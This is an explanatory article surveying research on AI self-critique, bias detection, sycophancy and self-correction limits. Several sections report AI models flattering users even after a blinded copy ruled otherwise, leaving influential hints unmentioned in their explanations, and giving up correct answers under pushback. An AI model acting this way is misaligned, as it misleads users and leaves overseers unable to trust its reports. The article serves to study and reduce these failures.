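# AI systems that critique their own answers: exposing bias, raising counterarguments, and whether it makes them more reliable

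## What self-critique is and why it might make a system safer

In self-critique, an AI system examines its own answer and states what may be wrong with it. People use it mostly with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They hope it will correct faults before anyone relies on the answer and warn readers about the faults that remain. It can take as little as one extra question in a chat, and developers also build it into training.

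In a published demonstration of the short form, a user gives a chatbot a list of words and asks it to put one of two names, "Sara" or "John", next to each. The chatbot assigns the names according to gender stereotypes. The user then types "Could you be wrong?", and the chatbot replies that its choices followed a stereotype, although the user never mentioned gender. The stereotyped choices are an example of bias, a systematic influence on an answer by something that should not affect it, in this case a first name.

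The same question also led ChatGPT to add evidence it had left out. Asked to describe the "too much choice effect", it gave the textbook account, in which shoppers offered 24 jams buy less than shoppers offered six. When then asked "Could you be wrong?", it added that some replications had failed to find strong effects and that publication bias might have inflated the early results.

These examples are single conversations, and nobody measured accuracy in them. Most of the questions came from articles about known weaknesses of language models, and the jam example came from a topic where the popular account leaves out evidence, so each first answer had a fault to find. The examples don't show how asking "Could you be wrong?" affects a sound answer. A model can always truthfully reply "yes", and it can write reasons for doubting almost anything. A proper test needs right answers as well as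 wrong ones, and the company TELUS Digital included both when it tested "Are you sure?" on four models, eCommerceNews reported.

### How a model writes, and how it can look back

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It writes one word or part of a word at a time, computing a probability for each candidate and then drawing one. Because of this drawing, called sampling, the same model can answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. The model's context is the text it works from as it writes, including the question, the earlier conversation and its own words so far. When a user asks "Could you be wrong?" in the same chat, the first answer is part of the context and influences the critique.

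Most current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers shape that reasoning with reinforcement learning: they score the model's outputs and adjust the network to make high-scoring outputs more likely. A program can score arithmetic by comparing the result with a known solution. Essays have no single correct answer to compare against, so developers often use a second model to judge the first one's output. A critic, meaning whatever writes a critique, has to identify what is wrong with the output, while a judge may return only a grade.

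*Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of self-critique. A pack of four razors costs $4.00, the shop offers a second pack free, and the buyer has a $2.00 coupon. The task is to find the cost of each razor if she buys two packs. Google's PaLM 2 added the price of both packs, subtracted the coupon, divided $6 by eight razors and answered 75 cents. The researchers then prompted the same model to analyse that response. It pointed out that the second pack was free, calculated that eight razors cost $2, or 25 cents each, and judged the answer incorrect.

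The full process has six steps, and that example covers most of them. The system gives a first answer. Something, here the researchers' prompt, raises a suspicion about it. The critic writes an objection, a stated reason why the answer may be wrong, which here was that she did not pay for the second pack. This objection was also a counterargument, because it argued for a different conclusion. Next comes a ruling on whether the objection is sound. If it is, the system writes a revised answer. Finally, it tells the reader what it changed or still doubts.

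Each step can fail while the others work. A model can fail to suspect an error, object to something harmless, accept a bad objection, or accept a good one and then revise badly. Asking "Could you be wrong?" produces objections and leaves the user to judge them, but many prompts combine the steps, which makes it hard to tell which one failed. One prompt in *Think²* (2026) shows the model its earlier answer, tells it to review its reasoning critically, and asks for the correct answer "now" if the old one is wrong, so the model objects, judges the objection and revises all at once. A more elaborate prompt in the same paper has five steps. The second asks the model to identify why the other options might be distractors, before it re-evaluates its own choice. Because this asks for reasons against the alternatives, a model that follows it may well end up defending its first answer.

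Self-critique is easy to confuse with some similar procedures. Asking the question again in a fresh chat samples another answer from the same probabilities, without examining the first. In voting, the user samples many answers and keeps the most common one. Luo and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each mathematics problem, and on the razor problem the right price came up about 93 times for every 100 appearances of the most common wrong one. A vote would have narrowly chosen the wrong price, while the critique found the free pack by reading a single answer. The researchers picked this example as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often critique beats voting. Review by a different model still involves an objection and a ruling, but another model acts as critic. That model may not share the first one's blind spots, although two models trained on similar text can easily have the same ones.

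### Reasons to expect it to work, and a reason to doubt it

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Finding the two prime numbers that multiply to 8,633 takes some searching, but checking that 89 times 97 equals 8,633 takes one multiplication. If a model is better at checking answers than at finding them, reviewing its own answer should catch errors that it could not avoid on the first attempt.

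How easy an answer is to check depends on the task. No single calculation can settle whether a piece of medical advice is sound. Ryo Kamoi, who surveyed the early research on self-correction with colleagues at Penn State, told Communications of the ACM for its article *Self-Correction in Large Language Models* that the bottleneck was detecting errors. The successes in that research often involved tasks with an obvious answer, where mistakes were easy to spot. Such tasks also tend to allow an external check that doesn't depend on the model's own judgement, such as running code or comparing the answer with a known solution. So the argument that self-critique works because checking is easy is strongest for the tasks that need self-critique least.

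The other reason for optimism is that a model may hold relevant knowledge that its first answer did not use. Its training text contains counterarguments, contrary findings and descriptions of common biases, but a question about jam does not necessarily lead the model to use them. The choice-overload exchange is consistent with this explanation, since ChatGPT mentioned the failed replications without a new source. So is the razor problem, where the model reached the right price on other runs almost as often as it wrote "75".

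One objection, which Luo and colleagues credit to earlier work by Saunders and others, is that a model aware of a flaw in its answer "would logically not produce faulty output in the first place".

A model can catch some of its own errors because it writes each word before the rest of the answer exists, while a critic reads the finished text. Sampling can also produce a wrong answer from a model that usually gets the problem right. Self-critique is less useful when the model's knowledge is itself wrong. If the training text mostly repeats a misconception, the critic will have the same misconception as the writer and will probably approve the answer. Catching errors is harder still in models that already check themselves during the chain of thought, because the errors that reach the user have survived a first round of checking.

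Correcting bias through prompts works only if models already understand bias, as Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models*. The chatbot that sorted words between Sara and John could name the stereotype, so it had the concept in some form. But the demonstration contained only stereotyped sortings, so it cannot show whether the chatbot can tell them from innocent ones.

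### What people gain by doubting themselves

The question "Could you be wrong?" comes from research on human judgement. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, trace the underlying idea to Francis Bacon, who noticed that people fail to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. In two experiments, one on how people absorb new evidence about social issues and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality, leading people to consider the opposite corrected bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. This suggests a reason to ask an AI system for specific contrary possibilities rather than simply telling it to be unbiased.

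In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) asked participants to answer two-choice questions and estimate the probability that they were right. Participants' confidence matched their knowledge markedly better when they first had to list reasons for and against each option. The psychologist Gary Klein described a related method, the pre-mortem, for business readers in 2007. A team about to start a project imagines that the project has already failed and writes down why. This makes it easier for people to voice doubts that they would otherwise keep to themselves.

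*The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2009) reports the experiment closest to an AI system's second pass over its own answer. Herzog and Hertwig asked 101 students in Basel to estimate the dates of 40 historical events. Half then simply guessed again. The other half were told to assume their first estimate was "off the mark", think of reasons why, work out whether those reasons suggested it was too high or too low, and give a new estimate. Herzog and Hertwig then averaged each person's two estimates.

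Averaging the two guesses helps because errors on opposite sides of the truth partly cancel. If an event happened in 1800 and the guesses are 1810 and 1780, the second guess is twice as far off as the first, but the average is 1795, only five years off. In general, if the first guess misses by *e*, the average is closer to the truth than the first guess whenever the second misses by less than *e* on the same side or less than 3*e* on the other side. In this example, the second guess could be anywhere between 1770 and 1810.

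Averaging with the self-doubting guess reduced error by 4.1 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for people who simply guessed again and 7.1 for averaging with a stranger's guess. The gain came from combining the guesses. The self-doubting guess alone was not reliably more accurate than the first, and 12 of the 50 people who followed the instruction were less accurate even after averaging. A chatbot that replaces its first answer with a revised one loses the benefit of averaging, and answers to many questions, like which name goes with a word, can't be averaged.

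Even the advantage over guessing again is in dispute. White and Antonakis reanalysed the same data in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments* and found that people who were only asked again repeated their first guess about 20% of the time, compared with under 1% of the time for people told to doubt their first guess. Herzog and Hertwig had used each person's median improvement across the 40 events. Because a repeated guess counts as zero improvement, that median was exactly zero for 29 of the 51 people who guessed again. White and Antonakis instead compared each person's typical error before and after averaging, and found that it fell by 5.1 years in both groups.

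Herzog and Hertwig (2013) replied in *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, conceding that the advantage of considering the opposite depends on the accuracy measure. They defended their own measure, arguing that people's reluctance to change their minds is a psychological fact that belongs in the analysis. That is a fair point about people, but the reanalysis is more relevant to how far off the final estimates are. By its measure, asking people to consider the opposite did no better than asking for a plain second guess. Anyone who reports that self-critique improved an AI system's answers should therefore compare it with simply asking again.

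It is also unclear how much of this carries over to machines. The overview *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* notes that people and models can appear to monitor their own knowledge in similar ways, but stresses that many differences remain. A student who guesses again has forgotten some of the first attempt and may be tired or bored, whereas a model has its whole first answer in context.

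### Two separate safety claims

Supporters of self-critique make two claims that are easy to confuse. They say that it improves answers and that it better warns people about the answers they receive.

Testing the first claim requires counting changes in both directions. A helpful flip changes a wrong answer to a right one, and a harmful flip does the reverse. If a system is right 80% of the time, it has four right answers it could make wrong for every wrong one it could fix, so even a modest rate of harmful flips can cancel the benefit. Models do abandon right answers under pressure from users. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a study by UNESCO and University College London in which all 15 models gave up a significant share of correct answers about climate when the researchers pushed back. Some people extend the first claim from answers to conduct. The forum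 post *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop* proposes that better self-checking could keep a system from actions it would not "endorse on reflection". Preventing such actions would matter more than correcting an arithmetic answer, but counting flips on arithmetic problems provides little evidence that self-checking can do it.

A system that fails to correct a wrong answer might still show the reader which part to check. Such warnings matter because AI advice can make people less willing to leave a question unanswered. IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain* reports an experiment in which people with access to AI advice declined to answer 6% of the questions, while people without it declined 36%. But a warning only helps if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Suppose one answer in five is wrong, and the system objects to 90% of its wrong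 answers and also to 90% of its right ones. An objection then tells the reader nothing, because the chance that the answer is wrong is still one in five. If the system objects to only 30% of its right answers, an objection raises that chance to about 43%.

Testing the first claim means comparing answers before and after the critique, including answers that were right to begin with. Testing the second requires, in part, studying whether people notice the warning and whether they then trust wrong answers less without also trusting right ones less.

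## Comparing answers to expose inconsistency and bias

A system can find reasons to doubt its answer, without writing a critique, by answering again and comparing the results. Asking the same question several times, or in different wordings, exposes guesswork because guesses tend to change from run to run, but it doesn't expose an influence that affects every run. To find that, someone has to change or remove the suspected cause, such as an applicant's race, and see whether the answer changes.

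### Disagreement as a warning

Repeated sampling first became popular as a way to get better answers. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 chains of thought for each problem and chose the most common final answer. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B on grade-school math word problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. They explained this by suggesting that many sound lines of reasoning lead to the one correct answer, while mistaken ones lead to different answers. If so, a split vote also suggests that the answer may be wrong, and a system can use it to trigger a closer look or a second attempt.

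Counting votes is easy when the answers are numbers or letters. With sentences, a program first has to decide which answers mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, give the example of a model that they asked for the target of the drug sotorasib. Sometimes it answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Their method samples ten answers and groups together any that imply each other. It then computes

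semantic entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*,

where *p* is the share of answers in a group and the sum runs over the groups. Six answers of "C" and four of "D" give an entropy of 0.67. Ten answers of "D" give zero, and so do ten answers of "C".

Farquhar and colleagues scored the method by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task, against 0.69 for a version that used only the probability of the wording, without accounting for meaning. They claimed success only for arbitrary errors like the sotorasib one. In the University of Oxford's *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence* (2024), Farquhar said, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes,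 this new method won't catch that."

### Errors that repeat

Consistent mistakes are common. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent when a model's default answer is wrong and 15 further samples all mean the same thing. On science questions put to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, semantic entropy scored 0.88 when the errors varied and 0.46 when they were self-consistent. That drop is nearly true by definition, since an error that never varies has no entropy to detect. More worryingly, across nine models from two families, the larger models made far fewer varying errors, but their self-consistent errors were about as frequent or slightly more so.

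In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in newer models. On OpenAI's GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy scored between 0.48 and 0.62 on seven datasets. Depending on the dataset, every sample had the same meaning for 39% to 99% of the questions that drew fabricated answers. A score based on the probabilities of individual words did better on all seven datasets, but it also missed fabrications that the model wrote with high probability each time.

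Rewording a question is a stricter test than repeating it, but many errors survive that too. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions, most of them from professional exams. The study varied each question in up to ten ways, for example by paraphrasing it, reordering the options, translating it or adding irrelevant text, and scored how well the answers agreed. About 34% of the answers with low agreement were wrong, compared with 6% of those with high agreement. But nine in ten answers had high agreement, so that group still contained 60% of all the errors. For 78% of those errors, the model gave the identical wrong answer to every variant. Keeping only the consistent answers would cut the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%, and asking more times would not remove most of the remaining errors.

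*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) contains a short proof that shows when agreement can mislead. It treats a model as giving each possible answer with some probability over equivalent wordings of a question. If the most common answer is wrong, the agreement is the probability of that answer. If no single wrong answer ever accounts for more than half of the total probability of being wrong, any answer given more than half the time must be right. If the limit is a third, an answer given more than a third of the time must be right. If one wrong answer can account for all of it, even a unanimous answer may be wrong. Nobody can tell which case applies to a new question without already knowing the right answer.

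Chain-of-thought reasoning seems to make models' errors less frequent but harder to catch by repeated sampling, because the wrong answers agree more often. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) compared the same Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off. Each model answered each problem eight times, and Althoubi calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. If five of the eight answers are wrong and three of those five agree, that chance is (3 × 2)/(5 × 4), or 0.3. Reasoning raised it in all ten comparisons. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model. The result held when Althoubi looked only at problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes. Reasoning also made the models right more often, and it cut the share of problems on which most samples were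 wrong from 37% to 14%.

The order of a question's answer options can also make samples agree on a wrong answer. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples and found that when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed on a graduate-level science question, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. Some of the agreement came from a preference for particular positions in the list. According to Althoubi's summary, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29% when Ding shuffled the options. Samples drawn with the options in a fixed order all share that preference, so comparing them doesn't reveal it unless the options are shuffled.

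### Removing the suspect fact

The same trick works for any fact that someone suspects of causing bias. Suppose a model decides loan applications. With the applicant's race in the prompt, it says "yes" in 5 runs out of 100. Without it, the model says "yes" in 70. The bias on this case is the answer with the fact minus the answer without it:

bias = P(yes, with the fact) − P(yes, without it) = 0.05 − 0.70 = −0.65.

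Asking a hundred times with the race included would have shown 95% agreement on "no" and raised no suspicion.

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) uses the same subtraction for planted cues, such as a user's stated opinion that option B is correct. Each question runs once with the cue and once without. The cue always names a wrong option, so a move towards it is never an improvement.

Researchers often do this subtraction in logits, the scores a model gives to each candidate for its next word. The difference between two logits equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. In the loan example, "yes" minus "no" is ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85 without the race and ln(0.05/0.95) = −2.94 with it. The bias is −3.79 logits, so mentioning the race divides the odds of a "yes" by about 44. Comparing logits can reveal a bias even when it rarely changes the final answer. If the probability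 of "yes" had started at 99.9%, the same bias would have lowered it to 96%, and the model would almost always still have said "yes".

In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) used this measure to test two models, GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, for race and gender bias. They started from scenarios by Tamkin and colleagues (2023) in which someone must make a decision, such as whether to approve a loan or award a scholarship. A language model had written those prompts separately for each group, and they differed in more than race and gender. One scenario described 60-year-old military recruits as "young", "old" or "elderly" depending on their group. Christian and Mazor therefore wrote a single template for each of 65 scenarios and filled in two genders and four races, which gave 520 prompts.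 Another 65 prompts used "they" and didn't mention race or gender. In every scenario, "yes" was the good outcome for the person the decision was about.

The researchers dropped age because they could not separate proper from improper uses of it. For example, the original prompts included 100-year-olds talking to a military recruiter. Subtraction measures how much a fact influences an answer, but people still have to decide whether that influence is appropriate.

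### Telling a model to ignore what it has read

Christian and Mazor then told the models not to discriminate, to ignore race and gender, or to say what they would have decided without knowing either. In a fourth attempt, the conversation included a redacted version of the scenario, and they told the model to consider only that version. The table shows the average absolute difference, in logits, between each model's answer and its answer to the prompt without race and gender.

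| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Consider only the redacted version | 3.81 | 7.25 |
| Imagine not knowing | 5.46 | 9.24 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blinded ones. For GPT-4.1, a gap of 3.85 logits corresponds to a 47-fold change in the odds of "yes", and a gap of 9.24 logits corresponds to a change of about 10,000-fold.

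These figures don't count changed decisions, for the reason given in the loan example. They also mix differences between groups with shifts that move all the answers in one direction, whatever the group. For example, "imagine not knowing" made a "yes" much more likely, especially where the blinded answer was "no". When Christian and Mazor tested for group differences separately, the instructions helped somewhat, but both models still favoured Black applicants under each of the three plain instructions. The redacted version removed the measurable group differences, but its answers were still far from the blinded ones.

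Averages over groups can also hide reversals. In the scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 originally favoured male applicants by 0.67 logits, but disfavoured them by 1.95 logits when told to imagine not knowing their gender.

So asking a model to set a fact aside doesn't recover the answer it would have given without it. Christian and Mazor point out that people have the same difficulty, citing research on hindsight bias. A person can't go back to not knowing a fact, but a developer can start a new run of the model without it.

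### Consulting a blinded copy

Christian and Mazor gave both models a tool that sends a prompt to a blinded copy, a fresh run of the same model with no access to the conversation. The model can remove the suspect information from the prompt, then read the copy's answer before giving its own. The removed information can't directly influence the copy, but any remaining clues to it can.

The models often did this badly on their own. When told to imagine not knowing, GPT-4.1 used the tool 35% of the time and Qwen 8%. When told only not to discriminate, they almost never used it. GPT-4.1 always removed explicit mentions of race and gender, but 18% to 33% of its prompts kept "he" or "she". Some prompts left out the question, as though the copy could read the earlier conversation.

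Christian and Mazor then gave the models a proper blinded answer, supplied by a copy of the model, to see how they would use it. They calculated the final probability of a "yes" by allowing for both possible replies from the copy. Suppose that the copy says "yes" 70% of the time, and that the original model says "yes" 95% of the time after a "yes" from the copy and 10% of the time after a "no". The final probability is 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.10, or just under 70%. The more closely the model follows its copy, the closer it ends up to the blinded answer. Both models mostly followed the copy. Under all three instructions, the gap was smaller than with no instruction, and no significant difference between groups remained.

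They also tested sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user. They wrote 60 disputes between two people, such as roommates who disagree about cleaning. Every prompt contained both accounts in full and asked whether the model sided with "You" or "Them". Only the order of the accounts and the label saying which one was the user's changed. Labeling an account as the user's raised GPT-4.1's support for it by 9.34 logits on average, and Qwen's by 16.10. Telling the models "Do not be sycophantic" overcorrected GPT-4.1, biasing it against the user by 5.94 logits, and barely helped Qwen.

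For the blinded copy, Christian and Mazor replaced the labels with "Person D" and "Person Q". This reduced sycophancy more than any instruction had, but did not remove it, because the models sometimes overrode the copy. GPT-4.1 accepted 83% of blinded verdicts that favoured the user and 76% of those that went against the user. Qwen accepted 94% and 89%. Christian and Mazor conclude that both models were sometimes "knowingly sycophantic", since they had the blinded verdict and still gave the user a better result.

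"Knowingly" may be too strong. The labels saying which side was the user's were still in the model's context when it made its final ruling, and they could have influenced that ruling as they had the first answer. The difference in acceptance rates is real either way. The method also leaves a record of the redacted prompt, the copy's verdict and the final answer, so a reviewer can count how often the model overrules its copy and in whose favour.

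Blinding only works on facts that someone thinks to remove, and it doesn't prevent prejudice triggered by the remaining text. Sometimes the removed fact matters, and Christian and Mazor accept that fairness can depend on knowing certain facts about a person.

### Why asking for an explanation is not enough

It would be simpler to ask a model what influenced its answer, and *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows how to check the reply, using a model that judges people's behaviour. The prompt says that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and the model explains that this seems generous. If the judgement changes when the prompt says that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, a faithful explanation should mention the secrecy, because that is the one thing known to have made a difference.

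Models often don't mention a cue that influenced their answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues showed that a planted cue, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, could change a model's answers without ever appearing in its chain of thought. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions for models trained to reason at length. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

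Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 40% to 90%, so omission isn't inevitable in reasoning models. The rates also varied with the kind of hint, averaging 54% when the hint was the user's own opinion.

A keyword search also found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning text but only 28.6% of the answers that followed. These rates are uncertain, because a keyword can show that a model mentioned the hint without showing that it admitted being influenced. Young found elsewhere that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. But no plausible classification error would account for a gap of almost 60 points, and most users read only the answer.

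This limits any self-critique that works from the finished answer. A critic checking that answer for bias will usually find a tidy argument that doesn't mention what influenced it. The critic has a better chance if it can also read the reasoning text, and developers have begun training models to disclose such influences in a separate confession. Researchers can tell that an explanation left something out only because they first ran the question without the hint. When a second run is practical, it gives better evidence of bias than the explanation does.

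### AI judges that review their own verdicts

AI judges that compare other models' outputs have known biases. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge can correct these biases by reviewing its own verdicts. They covered seven biases: favouring an answer because it is listed first, is longer, is supposedly preferred by most people, has a positive tone, cites authorities, sounds confident or has polished formatting. The study used three models, Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4 26B.

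In this method, the judge first picks a winner. The same model then acts as critic. It receives the question, the candidates, the verdict and a definition of one bias, and reasons about whether that bias affected the verdict. Finally, the judge receives this analysis and decides again.

Scores rose in 20 of the 21 pairings of model and bias. The largest gain was for Gemma on length bias, where accuracy went from 76.4% to 91.6%. The only score that fell was gpt-oss-120b's on position bias, from 80.0% to 78.2%. Yin and colleagues measured position bias by swapping the order of the answers and counting how often the verdict stayed the same.

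A model might be reluctant to find fault with a decision it recognises as its own, so Yin and colleagues ran a control on Claude. They told the critic half the time that the verdict was its own and half the time that it came from a different model. Scores under the two labels differed by at most 0.8 percentage points on any bias. Claude was the critic in both conditions, so the control can't show whether a different critic would have caught other errors.

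Naming the bias helped more than the averages suggest. When the critic was told to look for "any systematic bias", Claude's accuracy on length bias rose only from 94.0% to 94.8%, but it reached 98.6% when the prompt named the bias. On authority bias, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.8% with the general prompt and to 84.4% with the bias named. Giving the critic definitions of all seven biases, without saying which one applied, closed most or all of the gap on both. The ordinary judging prompt already told the model to be objective, so these results fit Lord and colleagues' finding that people benefit more from considering a specific contrary possibility than from being told to be fair.

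Each question in the authority bias test paired a wrong answer that had citations with a right answer in casual, hesitant language. Claude initially misjudged 106 of 500 cases. Self-review fixed 28 of these and didn't make any correct verdicts wrong. When Yin and colleagues instead warned Claude about authority bias before it judged, it got 62 of the 106 right, and its overall accuracy reached 90.6%.

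In one case, Claude judged two answers to a question about what link Andrew Wakefield's *Lancet* paper on autism had confirmed. The first answer was, with some hesitation, that there was no link between the MMR vaccine and autism. The second was that Wakefield had documented a link. Claude picked the second. As critic, it then noted that the journal had retracted the paper and that the research was fraudulent, but still concluded that the verdict showed no bias because the second answer addressed the question more directly. Yin and colleagues found that in most of the failures, the critic recognised that the citation was fabricated and the claim false, but cleared the judge of bias because there was an innocent reason for the choice.

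The prompt made that outcome more likely. The critic had to decide whether the verdict showed bias, not whether it was correct, and to answer "No" in ambiguous cases, even though a judge's motive is nearly always ambiguous. The warning avoided this problem by instructing the judge to give citations no weight while it was still deciding.

That advantage may shrink outside the test. In the authority cases, the citations were always attached to the wrong answer, so a judge that always preferred the answer without citations would have scored 100%. Real answers often cite real sources, and a judge that discounts them all would sometimes ignore good evidence. This problem may have appeared in the test too. Fixing 62 errors should have brought Claude to 91.2%, but it scored lower, so the warning must also have made it change three correct judgments to wrong ones.

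The tasks differ, which may explain why warnings worked for these judges when instructions to ignore race and gender had failed. A model comparing two factual claims can check them against what it has learned, and a warning directs it to do that. A model deciding on a scholarship has no correct answer to check. To ignore race and gender, it has to reproduce the decision it would have made without knowing them, and its context doesn't include that decision.

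Blinded copies could also help test the judges. Someone could delete the citations from both answers, run the judge again and see whether the verdict changed, whereas the critic could only speculate about the citations' influence. This would work for most of the authority cases, where the answers make sense without the citations, but not for the Wakefield question, which is about the paper itself.

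## Why a system misses its own errors

A copy of a model that isn't shown an applicant's race still has the same misconceptions as the model that consults it. A system may miss its own error because it lacks the knowledge to recognise it, or because it doesn't apply that knowledge to an answer that appears as its own. Researchers can separate these causes by placing the same error elsewhere in the conversation and checking whether the model corrects it.

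### When the critic has the same misconception

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong, 12 because of a misconception and eight because of slips. The same model then reviews its answers. Even if it approves all 80 right answers and catches all eight slips, it also approves the 12 answers based on the misconception, because it still holds that misconception. Of the 92 answers it approves, 12 are wrong, so the review lowers the error rate only from 20% to 13%.

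Asking the critic to check again doesn't help if it misses the same errors each time. If the same 12 errors survive every round, 87% of the approved answers are right, however many times they have been approved. If the critic's misses were random instead, each error would have a 60% chance of surviving one round and about an 8% chance of surviving five. One or two errors would remain, and 98% of the answers approved five times would be right.

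Brilliant (2026), in *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs*, gives a formal version. Let *T* record whether the answer is right, *G* the answer itself, *S* the critic's score, and *Z* which of the model's blind spots, if any, the question falls into. The main assumption is that for anyone who knows *G* and *Z*, the score *S* adds no information about *T*. In other words, the critic reads the question but learns nothing from it about correctness that the blind spot doesn't already determine. It follows that

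I(*T*; *S* | *G*) ≤ I(*T*; *Z* | *G*),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, here for someone who has already seen the answer. The proof is short. Under the assumption, *S* and *Z* together reveal exactly as much about *T* as *Z* does alone. *S* alone can't reveal more than the two together, so it can't reveal more than *Z*. The same argument covers any number of critiques, provided the assumption holds for all of them jointly.

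Brilliant stresses that this doesn't prove the ceiling is low. In the example above, if *Z* records only whether a question touches the misconception, the assumption fails, because the critic distinguished the eight slips from the right answers and *Z* doesn't. If *Z* also marks the slips, the assumption holds, but *Z* then identifies exactly which answers are wrong, and the ceiling is as high as it can be. Brilliant therefore wants researchers to fix the list of blind spots before looking at the critic's verdicts.

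Brilliant also shows that if a critic approves at least a share *q* of wrong answers, its approval can multiply the odds that an answer is right by at most 1/*q*. This limit depends only on *q*, which researchers can measure. The critic in the example approved 12 of 20 wrong answers, so *q* is 0.6. Its approval moved the odds from 80:20 to 80:12, a factor of 1.67, the maximum for that *q*. A critic that approved 99% of wrong answers could raise the odds by only about 1%.

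Critics seem to approve too many wrong answers that resemble their own. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), Lu, Teehan and colleagues had models solve problems from nine datasets and judge their own and one another's solutions. They measured each critic's gain, which is the share of approved answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. If 80% of all answers are right and 87% of approved answers are, the gain is 7 points. Gains were smallest when models judged their own solutions and largest when they judged solutions from a different family of models. The more alike two models' solutions were, the more often one approved the other's wrong answers.

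### The same error in a different place

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) looked for knowledge that models have but don't use. Tsui planted identical errors either in the model's own reply, which the model then continued, or in the user's message, which the model then answered. In the simplest case, the planted error was that 1 + 1 equals 3. The model pointed out the mistake when it was in the user's message, but when it was in the model's own reply, the model ended the reply without correcting it.

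Tsui's measure, the self-correction blind spot, compares how often the model reaches the right answer in the two cases:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in its own reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

If a model recovers from 28% of errors in its own reply and from 80% of the same errors in the user's message, its blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 openly available models with no training in long reasoning, and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

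Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, although the word gives no information about the problem. Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. Developers usually fine-tune chatbots on polished answers, and in the usual datasets the median answer contained no words like "Wait" or "Hold on". In two datasets written by reasoning models, the median answers contained 30 and 170 such words. When Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of these datasets, its blind spot shrank by 76%. Models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot.

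The two conditions differ in more than who appears to have written the error. A model is expected to reply to a user's message, but it has to interrupt itself to correct an error in its own. Tsui couldn't vary these two differences separately, and so claims only that the error's position in the conversation matters.

The results were also much weaker for errors that models had made themselves. When Tsui moved these natural errors to the user's message, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, so a model that misses its own error will usually miss it in a user's message too. Tsui treats these figures as a lower limit on the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. For the rest, the models may have lacked the knowledge, or moving the errors may not have been enough to make them use it.

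Where an answer appears in the conversation also matters when someone asks the model to judge it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write fixes for software bugs and rate them from 0 to 10, and used the projects' tests to check which fixes worked. When a model saw its fix in a new conversation, its ratings separated working fixes from failing ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The score fell to 0.92 when the model rated the fix in the next turn of the same conversation, and to 0.89 when it wrote the fix and the rating in one reply. It fell mostly because the models gave failing fixes higher ratings. Just telling a model who had written the code made little difference, as in Yin and colleagues' control with Claude.

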